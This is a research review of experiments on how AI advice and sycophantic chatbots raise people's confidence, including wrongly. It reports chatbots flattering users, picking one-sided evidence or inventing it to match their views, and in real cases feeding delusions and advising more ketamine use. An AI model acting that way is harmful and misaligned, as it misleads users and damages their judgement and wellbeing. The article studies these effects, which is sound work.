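*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment. Confidence tended to rise when the AI's suggestion matched a person's first answer and fall when it didn't, though it fell less among people who adopted the AI's answer than among those who kept their own. Agreement from AI can mislead experts too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake.

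In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people making predictions about income, reoffending and dating became more confident when a panel of AIs was unanimous and less confident when the AIs disagreed with each other. This is agreement among advisors rather than with the user, so it could also make people surer of an answer they had not given themselves.

### Surer of right answers and of wrong ones

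In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022) tested whether AI advice raises confidence only in correct answers, which would do little harm. In their 2019 experiment, 458 people in the United States each sorted the same 100 images into categories such as dog breeds, choosing from ten options and rating their certainty from 1 to 4. One group had no help, a second saw the category that an image-recognition AI suggested, and a third also saw how certain the AI was. The AI was right about 77% of the images.

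The averages below follow from the researchers' statistical model.

| Participant's answer | No advice | AI's suggestion | AI's suggestion and its certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.52 | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Wrong | 2.96 | 3.23 | 2.88 |
| Difference | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

People who saw only the AI's suggestion were more confident in their answers than people working alone, and the difference was more than twice as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Their confidence was therefore a poorer guide to which answers to trust. Showing them how certain the AI was reversed this, because they could then tell when a suggestion was unreliable.

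People with advice were also more accurate on average, so some of their extra certainty was warranted. The wrong answers in the table do not all concern the same images, because the AI corrected some mistakes and caused others. When Taudien and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each image, the AI's suggestion still raised certainty more in wrong answers than in right ones.

The experiment does not show whether agreement was responsible. Participants saw the AI's suggestion before giving any answer, so the researchers could not compare people whose answers the AI had confirmed with people whose answers it had contradicted. A participant who was sure of a wrong answer might have thought of it before seeing that the AI agreed, or might have copied it from the AI.

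A chatbot usually gives reasons as well as an answer, and reasons can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a small experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles before and after seeing an AI's label and its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7. The share of participants who chose the reference label rose from 68% to 76% when the AI's label matched it, and fell from 26% to 18% when the AI's label differed.

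Confidence and accuracy can also rise together. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), when the AI answered every fact-checking question correctly, participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80%, and they held their beliefs more strongly.

### Picking up the AI's confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people absorb an AI's level of confidence as well as its answers. They asked 270 people to make 120 income predictions each: 40 alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence as a percentage, and another 40 alone. Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer to the AI's when they worked alone again. The shift was weaker among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right.

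Agreement seems to have brought people's confidence closer to the AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* reports that people's average confidence was 3.3 points away from the AI's when their final answers matched and 6.8 points away when they differed. However, many of the people who agreed had switched to the AI's answer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of confirming a view they already held.

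Such a drift could lower confidence as well as raise it, because an AI that admitted to being unsure would make a confident person less confident. A change in confidence does not bring a change in skill, and someone who has worked with an AI that sounds too sure may remain overconfident when making decisions alone. However, every group in the experiment worked with the AI in the middle stage, so practice at the task may account for some of the change.

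### Confidence in a faulty AI

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short justification each time.

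Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Yet they rated their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone.

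Part of that extra confidence was justified. When half of the chatbot's answers were correct, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than people without it. If confidence is read as the percentage of answers people expected to get right, those with the chatbot overestimated their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more of the faulty answers, so it was a poor guide to how much the chatbot had helped.

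In another of their experiments, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave measured confidence after every puzzle. Confidence was about as high when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among those without payment or feedback. On puzzles with a faulty chatbot, they answered 46% correctly, compared with 31% in the other group. Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment cannot show which helped.

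Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult an AI declined 6% of the time.

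When participants were not paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with AI answered 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. More people declined to answer in the group without AI, and they presumably reported low confidence. But even if all of them had reported zero, this would explain only about five points of the 46-point difference.

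In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering was therefore a small bet that made money on average only if the person was right more than half the time. In the experiment that measured confidence, payment led people to consult the AI on fewer of the six questions, 4.9 instead of 5.4. It also raised their accuracy from 10% to 17%, still well below the 33% for people who were paid the same way but had no AI. Confidence among people with AI stayed high, at 73.5.

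They also declined only 2% of the questions. At these rates, someone with the AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 8 cents. In a later experiment, the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question. People with AI then declined 8% of the questions, up from 2% without payment, while people without AI declined 41%.

We can infer little about chatbots in general from the loss of accuracy, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong. Other models they tried were often right on all but one of the six questions. A person who knows that chatbots are usually good at film trivia has some reason to trust one. The experiment shows how much that trust can raise people's confidence, and the money they risk, when the chatbot is wrong.

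### Following an answer and being confirmed in one's own

The experiments with faulty AIs mainly show deference, which means adopting an advisor's answer because of who or what gave it. An AI can only confirm an answer a person already has, and neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues recorded people's answers before they consulted the AI. The AIs in these experiments also did not adapt to what the user thought.

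People can become too sure of an answer either by deferring to an AI or by having it confirm what they already think. If two people start with opposite answers and defer to the same AI, they end up with the same answer. If the AI instead confirms each person's answer, they still disagree and both become surer. Deferring to a good advisor also corrects mistakes, which an advisor that only confirms does not do.

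The chatbot probably did agree with what some of Shaw and Nave's participants already thought, because its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind most easily. Without a record of participants' first thoughts, we can't tell how much of the extra confidence came from this agreement.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recorded participants' answers before they talked to a chatbot. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a chatbot that was always right far more than one that was always wrong (67% of the time against 21%). Without this feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them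 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38% of the time, and the researchers concluded that a good record made no difference.

These chatbots had to defend a fixed position, so they were not sycophantic in the sense of adopting the user's view. They could still flatter, and flattery was more closely associated with successful persuasion than any other strategy Jones and colleagues examined. A chatbot can therefore praise users while trying to change their minds, and an experimenter who varies its warmth and agreement together will not know which one affected them.

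### Chatbots with different degrees of sycophancy

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of a GPT-5.4-mini chatbot to vary how sycophantic it was. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, the "soft" version to be supportive and criticise gently, and the "hard" version to agree even if that made its answers less accurate. The fourth version had no special instructions.

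All four chatbots answered about 53–54% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly when nobody expressed a view. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to another set of questions, the objective version ended up right on 82% and the hard version on 9%. These scores measure the chatbots' accuracy, and a user who relied on one might do better or worse.

Naveed and Fain also tested the effects on people. Two hundred participants discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on two emails they had written. An AI grader then scored the emails from 0 to 5.

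| Version | Chatbot's accuracy after challenges | Discussions after which confidence fell | Average improvement in email score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft | 44.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

People who discussed policy with the objective version gave it lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three versions received. Its average trust rating was also lower than that of the version without special instructions (3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3). Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not make it significantly more popular. Without special instructions, it already sided with the user's stated opinion 72–80% of the time on three tests.

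Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions of the chatbot. Confidence was more likely to fall after a conversation with the objective version than with the ordinary one, but the evidence for an overall difference became borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The results suggest that an ordinary chatbot may spare people some doubts that a more objective one would raise, but they don't show that more sycophancy produces more confidence. Nobody discussed the topics without AI, so the average rise might also have come from putting an opinion into words.

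The emails improved by similar amounts whichever version people used. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since a complaint about the wrong headphones needs little expert criticism.

Ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction do not show whether users noticed that a chatbot was flattering them. A user might recognise flattery and enjoy it, or mistake it for an honest assessment and trust the chatbot more. People also had little chance to catch the hard version in an error, because the policy questions they discussed had no agreed answers.

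### Advice on planning an event

People often ask chatbots for help with tasks that have no single correct answer but can still go wrong. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had participants plan events such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. They rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after writing each plan.

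In the first of two experiments, 200 people in the United States could ask GPT-4 for advice, and did so on 81% of the events. Self-confidence rose more among people who declined the advice, while confidence in the AI rose more among those who asked for it. But people who felt sure of their planning were less likely to ask, so the two groups differed from the start.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. This time, seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI. Without random assignment, advice had seemed to go with a smaller gain in self-confidence, so studies that only compare people who use chatbots with people who don't could get the direction of the effect wrong.

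The first experiment offers some evidence on whether extra confidence would be justified. Plans written with advice contained 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. But the researchers had secretly removed an important step from the advice. That step appeared in 15% of plans by people who saw the advice and 30% of plans by people who declined it. Someone whose plan looks thorough may therefore be right to feel more confident in it, but also be less likely to notice a missing step.

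The experiments show that people can gain confidence in their own ability from work that is largely the AI's. Over half of the plans from people who took the AI's advice in the first experiment were more than 80% similar to it by the researchers' measure. The advice was the same for everyone, whatever their own ideas, so it was not confirming feedback.

### Judging separately and comparing

If agreement is informative only when the advisor judges independently, one remedy is to stop the person and the AI from influencing each other. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

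Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent. The method is right when the first person and the AI are both right, or when just one of them is right and the second person sides with them. Its accuracy is therefore

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

If each person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, this method is right 74% of the time. When the first person and the AI agree, their answer is right 86% of the time, as with the investor and the independent advisor. When they disagree, the final answer is right only 60% of the time, because the tie-breaker is no better than the first person. In this example, the method is more accurate than either person alone but less accurate than following the AI every time.

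Berger and colleagues applied the method to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. They combined judgements that people had made without AI, then compared the accuracy of the results with that of people who had seen the AI's advice. The method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

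Most of the gain came from disputed cases in which the AI was right. People who had received its advice gave up their own wrong answer only 34% of the time, whereas the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. The advised people deferred much less than those in the experiments with faulty chatbots, perhaps because people hold on to an answer once they have formed it. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people and AIs often make the same mistakes. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

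Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not usually close the gap. Berger and colleagues compared separate judgement with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations, and separate judgement was clearly more accurate in 11 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

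## The number-rule experiment and false certainty

A chatbot can make people surer of a mistaken idea without telling them they are right. If it picks examples that fit the idea, people may treat the examples as evidence for it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how a perfectly rational person would respond to such examples, then tested 557 people with a number puzzle from 1960.

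### The 2-4-6 task

The puzzle comes from *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. They tried to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and he told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

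The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Only six students got it right at their first announcement, while 22 announced a wrong rule and one never announced any. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. A student who believed this might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear each time that the numbers followed the rule. Every set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, so the student could keep testing such sets without ever finding the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 10 would have revealed it, because those numbers follow the rule but don't go up in twos.

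Of the 22 students who announced a wrong rule, 15 had tried no sets that conflicted with the reasons they had given. On average, the 22 tried fewer than four sets before they felt confident enough to announce a rule, compared with eight for the students who got it right.

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that testing examples that fit one's guess is often a good strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the guess is a narrower version of the true rule. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", a student who guessed "going up in twos" might have tried 1, 3, 5 and learned that the guess was wrong. If the guess is too broad, only examples that fit it can expose the error.

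Batista and Griffiths used "three even numbers" as their rule, but the AI supplied the sets, so participants could not discover a mistake by trying 1, 3, 5. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up in twos" could learn that this was too narrow only if the AI showed them a set such as 2, 8, 14. Wason's students were misled by tests they chose themselves, but here the AI's choices could mislead even people who would have chosen better tests.

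### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

In Batista and Griffiths' model, a user has several possible rules in mind and gives each a probability. The user tells a chatbot which rule they think is right, and the chatbot responds with an example. An honest chatbot ignores the guess and draws the example from the true process. A sycophantic one draws it from the examples that the guessed rule would produce. The user assumes that the chatbot is honest and applies Bayes' rule:

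new belief in a rule ∝ P(example | rule) × old belief in the rule

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the user rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the chatbot really is honest, the user's belief gradually concentrates on the rule that best matches the true process.

Suppose the user is considering only two rules, a broad one that is true and a narrow one that is false. The broad rule allows 50 sets of numbers, and only five of them fit the narrow rule. If all the sets a rule allows are equally likely, each of those five has a 1 in 5 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 50 chance under the broad one, making it ten times as likely under the narrow rule.

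A user who starts by giving the narrow rule a 20% chance has odds of 0.25 on it. One confirming set multiplies the odds by ten, to 2.5, and the user is now 71% sure of the narrow rule. A second set raises the odds to 25, which makes the user 96% sure, even though the narrow rule is wrong and both sets also fit the true rule.

The user's reasoning would be sound if the chatbot were honest. If the broad rule were true, an honest chatbot would show a set that fits the narrow rule only 10% of the time, and two in a row only 1% of the time. But a chatbot that looks for sets that fit the narrow rule will find them whichever rule is true. Such examples have a ratio of one in the odds formula for an advisor's agreement, so the user should have stayed at 20%.

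Not everyone will be misled, because some users will guess the broad rule. Batista and Griffiths assume that a person's chance of naming a rule equals their confidence in it. So if 100 users each start out 20% sure of the narrow rule and 80% sure of the broad one, 20 will name the narrow rule and 80 the broad one. The 20 see a set that fits the narrow rule and become 71% sure of it. Eight of the 80 happen to see a set that fits both rules, and they also become 71% sure of the narrow one. The other 72 see a set that breaks the narrow rule, so they reject it.

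Now 28 users give the narrow rule a 71% probability and the other 72 give it none, so the average is still 20%. With an honest chatbot, only ten of the 100 users would have seen a set that fits the narrow rule, and the average would have fallen to 7%, then to 1% after a second honest example.

Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same for any number of rules. Write P(h) for the user's belief in rule h, d for an example, and g for the rule the user names. Averaged over the guesses and the examples that could follow, the new belief in h is

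Σ_d [P(d | h) P(h) / Σ_k P(d | k) P(k)] × Σ_g P(d | g) P(g)

The fraction is Bayes' rule, and its denominator sums over all rules k. The last sum, which is the chance that a sycophantic chatbot shows example d, equals that denominator, so the two cancel, leaving Σ_d P(d | h) P(h). The chances of all the examples under a rule add up to one, so the result is P(h), the belief the user started with.

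Individual users still become more certain, even though the average belief across users does not change. After one round in the example, the average probability that users give to whichever rule they favour rises from 80% to 92%. If the conversations continue, about 80 of the 100 users end up practically certain of the right rule and about 20 of the wrong one.

The exact balance depends on people naming rules in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 users instead named the rule they thought more likely, they would all name the broad one, and the sycophantic chatbot would show them the same examples as an honest one. If they had favoured the narrow rule at first, they would all have moved further from the truth.

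### Five versions of GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths recruited their participants online and paid them $1.10 each. Everyone saw 2, 4, 6, wrote down a guess at the rule and rated their chance of being right from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then showed them just two more sets, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The researchers divided participants into five groups and gave the AI different instructions for each.

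| Group | How the AI chose the sets | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the true rule but not the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions on the sets, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the true rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No instructions beyond running the task | 5.9% |

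Between the first guess and the third, average confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and 5.4 points in the default group. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming group and 56.8 points in the random group. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the confirming group and fell by 15.8 points in the disconfirming group. As the model predicts, people whose examples fitted their guesses became more confident while still wrong.

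The default group matters most for ordinary users, and its confidence rose only slightly. The random group's confidence fell by 56.8 points on average, so it must have started at about 57% or higher, when members had seen only 2, 4, 6. Many rules fit those numbers, so people were overconfident before the AI had shown them anything. If the default group started at a similar level, its confidence finished above 60%, though only 5.9% of its members had found the rule. The large gap between the two groups arose mostly because the random sets made people doubt their guesses and the default AI's sets did not.

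Nobody did the task without AI, so we can't tell whether the AI caused even the 5.4-point rise. People who consider the same puzzle three times might become more confident anyway. Participants also rated their confidence in whichever rule they had just named, so some of the falls came from people who gave up one guess and tentatively tried another, rather than from people losing confidence in a single belief.

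In the random group, 16.1% of people left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. This difference cannot explain the main contrast. If everyone who left the random group had kept their original confidence, the group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points. If none of them would have found the rule, about 25% of the group would still have found it. The default group's small gain is less certain. If one person in ten had left after losing 50 points of confidence, counting them would erase the gain.

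The evidence on discovery is also mixed. The random group clearly did better than the default group, by 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). But the 5.7-point difference between the disconfirming and confirming groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). The evidence that the default group did worse than the disconfirming group is borderline. The difference was significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test (p = 0.043), but its ordinary 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

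So showing people examples that contradicted their guess lowered their confidence without clearly helping them find the answer. This may be because such examples can still fit a slightly different wrong rule. The set 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by 2" but fits "even numbers going up in equal steps", which the researchers would have marked wrong. A random set such as 44, 8, 20 would rule out both. The random group therefore got unusually useful evidence, which makes its 29.5% a demanding standard for a chatbot.

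Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default AI behaved indistinguishably from one told to confirm guesses. They infer this from how the two groups performed and do not report how many of the default AI's sets fitted people's guesses. Their equivalence test was also generous, treating differences of up to 11.9 percentage points in discovery rates as negligible. A group that found the rule three times as often as the default group could still have counted as equivalent.

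Participants earned the same whatever they answered, and none had to bet on a guess. The experiment therefore did not test whether the more certain participants would have risked more, and a study of thirty economic decisions, discussed later, is a reason not to assume they would.

### Longer conversations

Three rounds leave little time for beliefs to build on each other. Some people talk to chatbots for weeks and become dangerously confident of outlandish ideas, which researchers call delusional spiralling. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant, Eugene Torres, who started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

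They built a model to test whether sycophancy could produce such a spiral in someone who reasons perfectly. The user wants to know which of two statements is true, such as "vaccines are safe" or "vaccines are dangerous", and starts out thinking them equally likely. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each statement with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence and reports on one. The user then updates their belief using Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is honest.

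Each piece of evidence points to the truth 60% of the time and to the falsehood 40% of the time, so each report shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 in one direction or the other. In an honest round, the chatbot picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately. When a round is sycophantic, the chatbot aims only to please the user in that round, so it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence.

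Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic rounds from 0 to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. This takes 12 more reports for the falsehood than against it, since 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. With an honest chatbot, the chance of ever reaching that lead is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. Half of the users spiralled when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot even when only a tenth of the rounds were sycophantic.

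Feedback between the user and the chatbot causes part of the harm. When Chandra and colleagues replaced the sycophantic claims with random ones, some users still spiralled, but fewer did at every level. A random error is as likely to contradict the user's next opinion as to support it. A sycophantic claim makes the user more likely to repeat the same opinion, which the chatbot then supports again. Users who started with identical beliefs could therefore end up certain of opposite conclusions.

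Chandra and colleagues found that preventing a chatbot from making false claims made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. Their chatbot always told the truth but, in its sycophantic rounds, chose whichever of its two pieces of evidence suited the user better.

The model's numbers show why. If the user states the false opinion, this chatbot can support it unless both pieces of evidence point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). A fully sycophantic chatbot therefore reports evidence for the falsehood 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an honest one. If the user states the true opinion, the figure is only 16%. A user who believes the falsehood with probability b states it that often, so the overall chance of hearing evidence for it is

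0.64b + 0.16(1 − b) = 0.16 + 0.48b

This passes 50% when b is about 71%. Accurate reports tend to pull the user back towards the truth when b is below that point, and push the user further away when b is above it. The same could happen to an investor who has become very keen on a company if a chatbot kept finding genuine good news about it and leaving out the bad.

### When the user knows

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its claims but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. This user starts out thinking every level of sycophancy is equally likely, and revises that estimate along with their belief about vaccines. If the chatbot agrees suspiciously often, the user gives its claims less weight.

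Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped a great deal, but spirals were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when 10–50% of rounds were sycophantic. Above 50%, spirals became rarer because the user quickly noticed the pattern. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot could use only true evidence, and informed users spiralled more often with this chatbot than with one that made things up.

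These remaining spirals should be rare on average. A reasoner who understands the source correctly is wrong at most once in every 100 times they reach 99% confidence. If they start with even odds and the claim is false, they will therefore become that sure of it in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered equally likely. Chandra and colleagues accept that the increases can be small but note that even a tiny percentage of a billion users is a lot of people.

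Real users may do worse than the ideal user. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues cite experiments in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or liked it.

### What the model leaves out

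The simulated user receives only evidence about a single question, while real chatbots also praise people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user, for instance by describing an idea as worth billions. Such praise might make someone surer of their own abilities as well as of one belief, and the model cannot represent that effect.

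The model also fixes the chatbot's sycophancy at the start. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot adjusts its sycophancy to how satisfied the user is, which makes users spiral faster. In real conversations, users and chatbots seem to influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from conversations involving delusions. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the messages significantly better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. We can't tell from these logs how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

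Chandra and colleagues chose 99% as the confidence at which someone might act dangerously on a false belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. This threshold is an assumption, and the simulated users never act. Some people would cancel at 70% confidence, while others would keep the appointment however sure they felt, because a doctor or relative persuaded them to.

The simulated users have no doctors, relatives or newspapers to consult. *Teacher Knows It Best* points out that earlier models of spiralling leave out every influence except the chatbot. Evidence that the chatbot has not selected would pull many users back towards the truth, so the simulations probably exaggerate the danger for people who get plenty of such evidence. They may be more accurate for someone who, like Torres, has stopped talking to their family.

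## Experiments on political opinions and personal disputes

People also ask chatbots about gun control, or whether they were unfair to a friend, and nobody can mark their opinions right or wrong. Experiments on such conversations can measure how sure people become and what they say they will do next, but rarely how accurate they are.

### Talking politics with an agreeable chatbot

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test what happens when a chatbot agrees with people's politics. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people in the United States had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The researchers told the first group's chatbot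 to validate and affirm their view, told the second group's to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives, and gave the third group's no instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

Before and after the chat, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of that opinion. An opinion is more extreme the further it is from the middle of the scale. A person can be quite certain of a moderate opinion, such as that only a modest change in the law is needed.

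The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Overall, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot came away with more extreme opinions and more certainty. Disagreeable chatbots reduced both. Since the samples were roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans, an agreeable chatbot would tend to push the two sides further apart.

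Comparison with the group that talked about pets helps show that agreement raised certainty, not just that disagreement lowered it. But that group didn't discuss gun control, and people may become surer of an opinion simply by putting it into words. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who discussed gun control with a disagreeable chatbot became less sure.

Rathje and colleagues' main conclusions are about chatbots instructed to agree or disagree, so they are not evidence that an ordinary chatbot makes people more confident in their political opinions.

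Disagreement may not make everyone less certain. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* reports a 2025 experiment in which 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The chatbots seemed to persuade people with moderate views more easily, while some people with extreme views seemed to hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagreed. The researchers inferred this from reading the conversations and present it as a prediction to test. If it is right, average certainty could fall even while it rises among the people who were most certain to begin with.

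After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments were also more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is the result closest to overconfidence, of the kind Moore and Healy call overplacement. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally intelligent to start with, and a short chat about immigration does not make anyone more intelligent, so the higher ratings did not reflect greater intelligence. For anyone who had ranked themselves too low, however, a higher rating would have been a correction.

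### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeable chatbot can both validate a user's view and supply facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people. Some agreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others only validated the participant. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. They used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to check that the results did not depend on one company's model.

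The one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for the effect on enjoyment. Removing compliments from a chatbot could therefore make it less pleasant to use without making users much less certain. A chatbot that mentions only facts that support the user's view might increase certainty more than one that only offers praise.

One-sided facts can mislead people in the same way as the hand-picked examples in the number-rule experiment, even if every fact is true. Suppose ten facts bear on a gun law, five on each side, and a chatbot mentions three. If it picked them at random, all three would favour the user's side only one time in 12. A chatbot that picks facts to suit the user will mention three favourable ones every time.

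Participants seem to have thought the selection was fair. They rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They had good reason to think the disagreeable chatbots were biased, since the researchers had told those chatbots to challenge participants whatever they believed. But the sycophantic chatbots were just as one-sided, and participants who did not notice this would have had no reason to discount what they heard.

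### How often AI models take the user's side

In a personal dispute, the missing facts are often the other person's side of the story. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily 11 AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 models, and newer versions have since replaced most of them.

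On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisors endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models endorsed it about 87% of the time on average, which is 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts in which forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

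The study's headline result is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In its account of the research, Stanford University (2026) applies this figure to the general requests and the Reddit posts. The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. Readers could easily mistake it for a relative increase, which would put the models' rate on the general requests at only about 58%.

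The comparison with human advice has weaknesses. For the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero because the researchers picked only posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. For the general requests, the human advice came from newspaper-style columnists and the most popular Reddit replies, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Such advisors may be blunter than a friend. The rates also leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, and the typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

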